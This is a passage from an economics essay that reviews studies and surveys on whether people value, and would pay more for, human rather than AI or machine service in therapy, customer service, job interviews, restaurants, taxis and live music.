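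Students were more likely to intend to see a therapist if they believed that therapists give emotional support and practical help with coping. Belief in therapists' emotional support also strongly predicted this intention in the national sample. Worries about privacy with AI also pushed people towards therapists, and students' intentions depended a good deal on whether they could afford therapy.

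Emotional support is close to what Imas means by relational work, but companies can sell some of it without a person. Zhang and colleagues' review includes an experiment with 500 South Koreans, in which Kim and colleagues found that people would pay 2.31 dollars more a month for a mental health chatbot that showed emotion and responded with empathy. They would pay only 63 cents more for one that looked like a human instead of a robot. These sums are much less than a therapist's fee, but the software costs almost nothing to copy.

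Neuendorf, Angermayr and Scherr (2026), in *Trade-offs in mental health support*, asked 1,011 American adults which features they wanted from different kinds of support. From chatbots, as well as from online clinicians and online communities, people wanted attentive listening and the ability to assess several symptoms together. From in-person clinicians, they most wanted support that continued after the consultation and, again, the ability to assess several symptoms together. Continuing support could preserve more paid work than a single conversation because it takes more of the clinician's time, but the experiment didn't measure what people would pay for it.

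Preferences may also change with use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) finds that such support shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose it. A premium measured before people have tried a good chatbot may therefore differ from one measured afterwards.

No comparable experiment seems to put a price on a human teacher, childminder or carer for the elderly. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* covers learning among nine areas of life, but its 289 participants said what they would pay for an AI agent, not for a teacher. They were least willing to hand over tasks in mental health, physical health and professional work, and more willing in travel and communication. Participants who worried that automation would make an activity less fulfilling also wanted less automation.

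This is a serious gap, because teaching and care employ millions of people and Imas counts them as relational. Parents might pay a great deal for a person to look after a small child but very little for a person to explain algebra to a teenager.

### Customer service

People often avoid chatbots, mainly because chatbots waste their time. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent customer service experience. Between 77 and 79 per cent of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with 24 to 33 per cent of those who dealt with a person. But chatbots had solved the problem in only 34 to 42 per cent of cases, while people had solved it in 79 to 87 per cent.

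The researchers then ran experiments in which participants had to sit through the wait and earned a fixed reward once they had solved their problem. Suppose the queue for a human agent takes 10 minutes and the agent always succeeds. The chatbot answers at once and takes 2 minutes, but fails 40 per cent of the time, after which the customer has to join the 10-minute queue. Choosing the chatbot takes 6 minutes on average, so a customer who cared only about time would choose it. Participants chose the chatbot less often than such customers would.

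People avoided the bot even when they saw only descriptions of the two processes, without the labels "human" and "bot". They disliked the uncertainty and the possibility of a transfer to a second agent. They showed no detectable preference for the human when the process and results were the same and only the label differed.

When waits were long, people avoided the chatbot more if they knew it was one. Aversion to the chatbot also grew by a small but statistically significant amount when research assistants played the human agents in a live chat. Customers may therefore place a small premium on human service, but most of the apparent preference for people should disappear as chatbots fail less often.

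Commercial surveys are more optimistic. CX Dive, a trade publication, reports that more than two thirds of consumers in a 2026 survey by the software company Medallia expect that machines will handle basic service and human contact will become a premium feature. A YouGov survey for the insurer Zurich found that people were willing to pay more for empathetic human service. Neither result shows how much more people would pay. In a third survey, more than three quarters of consumers said that dealing only with a human always or often leads to better outcomes, but this is a belief about outcomes rather than a willingness to pay.

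A small premium could cover the extra cost of a human customer service agent. Kagan and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that chatbots save companies up to 70 cents per interaction. It would be worth providing a human agent to a customer who valued one at more than that, but most companies don't sell human support separately. They keep the savings from using chatbots, while customers lose time. The lack of a market price for human support is therefore weak evidence that nobody would pay for it.

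### Job interviews

In the largest experiment on human and machine service, most people who were offered a choice chose the machine. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI.

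Of the applicants who were given a choice and made one, 78 per cent picked the AI interviewer over a human recruiter. The share was 69 per cent among walk-in applicants and 82 per cent among those who applied remotely. Applicants could talk to the AI at any time, even straight after the invitation, but usually had to wait for a recruiter. The 78 per cent therefore reflects both what applicants thought of the interviewer and how much they valued a quick interview, and the experiment can't separate the two.

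The AI had advantages besides speed. Applicants who had no choice of interviewer rated the two about equally, although they found the AI less natural. Of those who spoke to the AI and answered a survey, 3.3 per cent reported gender discrimination, against 6 per cent of those who spoke to a recruiter. However, 5 per cent of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine.

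The AI also did the job well. Applicants it interviewed were 12 per cent more likely to receive a job offer and 17 per cent more likely to still be in the job a month later. A later version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), adds that the people hired were no less productive.

The American job seekers strongly preferred human involvement, which seems to contradict this result, but they were choosing who would make the hiring decision. In the Philippines, a human recruiter made every decision, whoever conducted the interview, and applicants knew this. Applicants may care about who judges them and much less about who asks the questions.

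That would count against Imas's example of the doctor, in which software does the diagnosis and the person has the conversation. It would also preserve less work, because judging an interview takes less time than holding one. If an interview lasts 20 minutes and a recruiter can review the recording in 5, applicants would still get a human decision, but the firm would need only about a quarter of the recruiters' time. Patients who hear bad news may feel differently, however, because unlike job applicants they may want comfort from the person they talk to.

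Applicants also paid nothing, since the employer bought the service. Employers sometimes have their own reasons to pay for a person. Jabarian and Henkel cite Choi and colleagues' finding that AI agents were less effective than people at collecting debts by phone. In that case, the lender pays for a human caller because debtors respond to people, even if they don't enjoy the call.

### Coffee shops, restaurants and taxis

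In real markets, the human version of a service usually differs from the machine version in other ways too. For example, the baristas Starbucks hired after cutting too many also shorten queues. If an extra barista costs 20 dollars an hour and each additional drink earns 2.50 dollars, the shop needs to sell eight more drinks an hour to cover that cost. Those sales could come from customers who like to chat or those who had been put off by the queue. The hiring therefore shows that Starbucks expected the extra staff to earn back their cost, but not whether customers valued the human contact.

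Restaurants have been able to automate part of a waiter's job since 2013, when Ziosk put ordering tablets in 125 branches of the chain Chili's. EIG concludes that diners value the waiter, because the United States still has 1.9 million waiters and the number is officially forecast to fall by only about 1 per cent over a decade. These figures are weak evidence, since a tablet only takes orders and payments and somebody still has to carry the food. It is better evidence that expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets and often employ more people per table, though their prices also cover better food and a nicer room.

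EIG's other cases have similar problems. Self-checkout has not replaced America's 3.2 million cashiers, but shoppers may choose a cashier to avoid the effort of scanning items themselves. The 67,500 remaining travel agents may have kept their jobs because some trips are complicated to arrange.

The premium for a human may be negative for taxis. Trammell expects many passengers to prefer a driverless Waymo to a car with a driver, and researchers could test this by comparing fares if they accounted for other differences between the trips, such as tips and waiting time. Suppose a Waymo costs 20 dollars and a ride with a driver costs 16 plus a 2-dollar tip. If the Waymo takes 3 minutes longer to arrive and the passenger values time at 30 dollars an hour, the extra wait is equivalent to another 1.50 dollars. A passenger who still takes the Waymo values it at least 3.50 dollars more than the ride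 with a driver.

Even that figure would combine dislike of drivers with the value passengers place on a smooth ride, perceived safety, the condition of the car and the novelty of riding without a driver. Novelty should wear off, so fares in cities where Waymo has operated for years would be a better guide than fares in new ones. Lower fares for driverless rides would also be weak evidence about demand, because a company may cut prices to win customers.

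### Live music

Music has the longest record of competition between people and machines. Edwin Votey invented the player piano, which plays by itself from a paper roll, in 1895. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, as EIG points out, although a player piano could play the same tune on the same instrument in the same room. This comes closer than any of the other markets to isolating the value of having a person perform, though a pianist can also take requests.

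Live concerts are a weaker test, because a concert offers a crowd, a night out and louder sound as well as a performer. Still, demand for live music has survived almost free recordings. EIG counts more than 200,000 musicians and composers in the United States, more than at any time since 1850.

One of EIG's readers pointed out that the number of musicians has grown only about two and a half times since 1900, while the American population has grown more than four and a half times. There are now a little over half as many musicians per person as in 1900, although Americans are far richer. Musicians' pay could have grown enough to make up the difference, but job counts don't measure pay.
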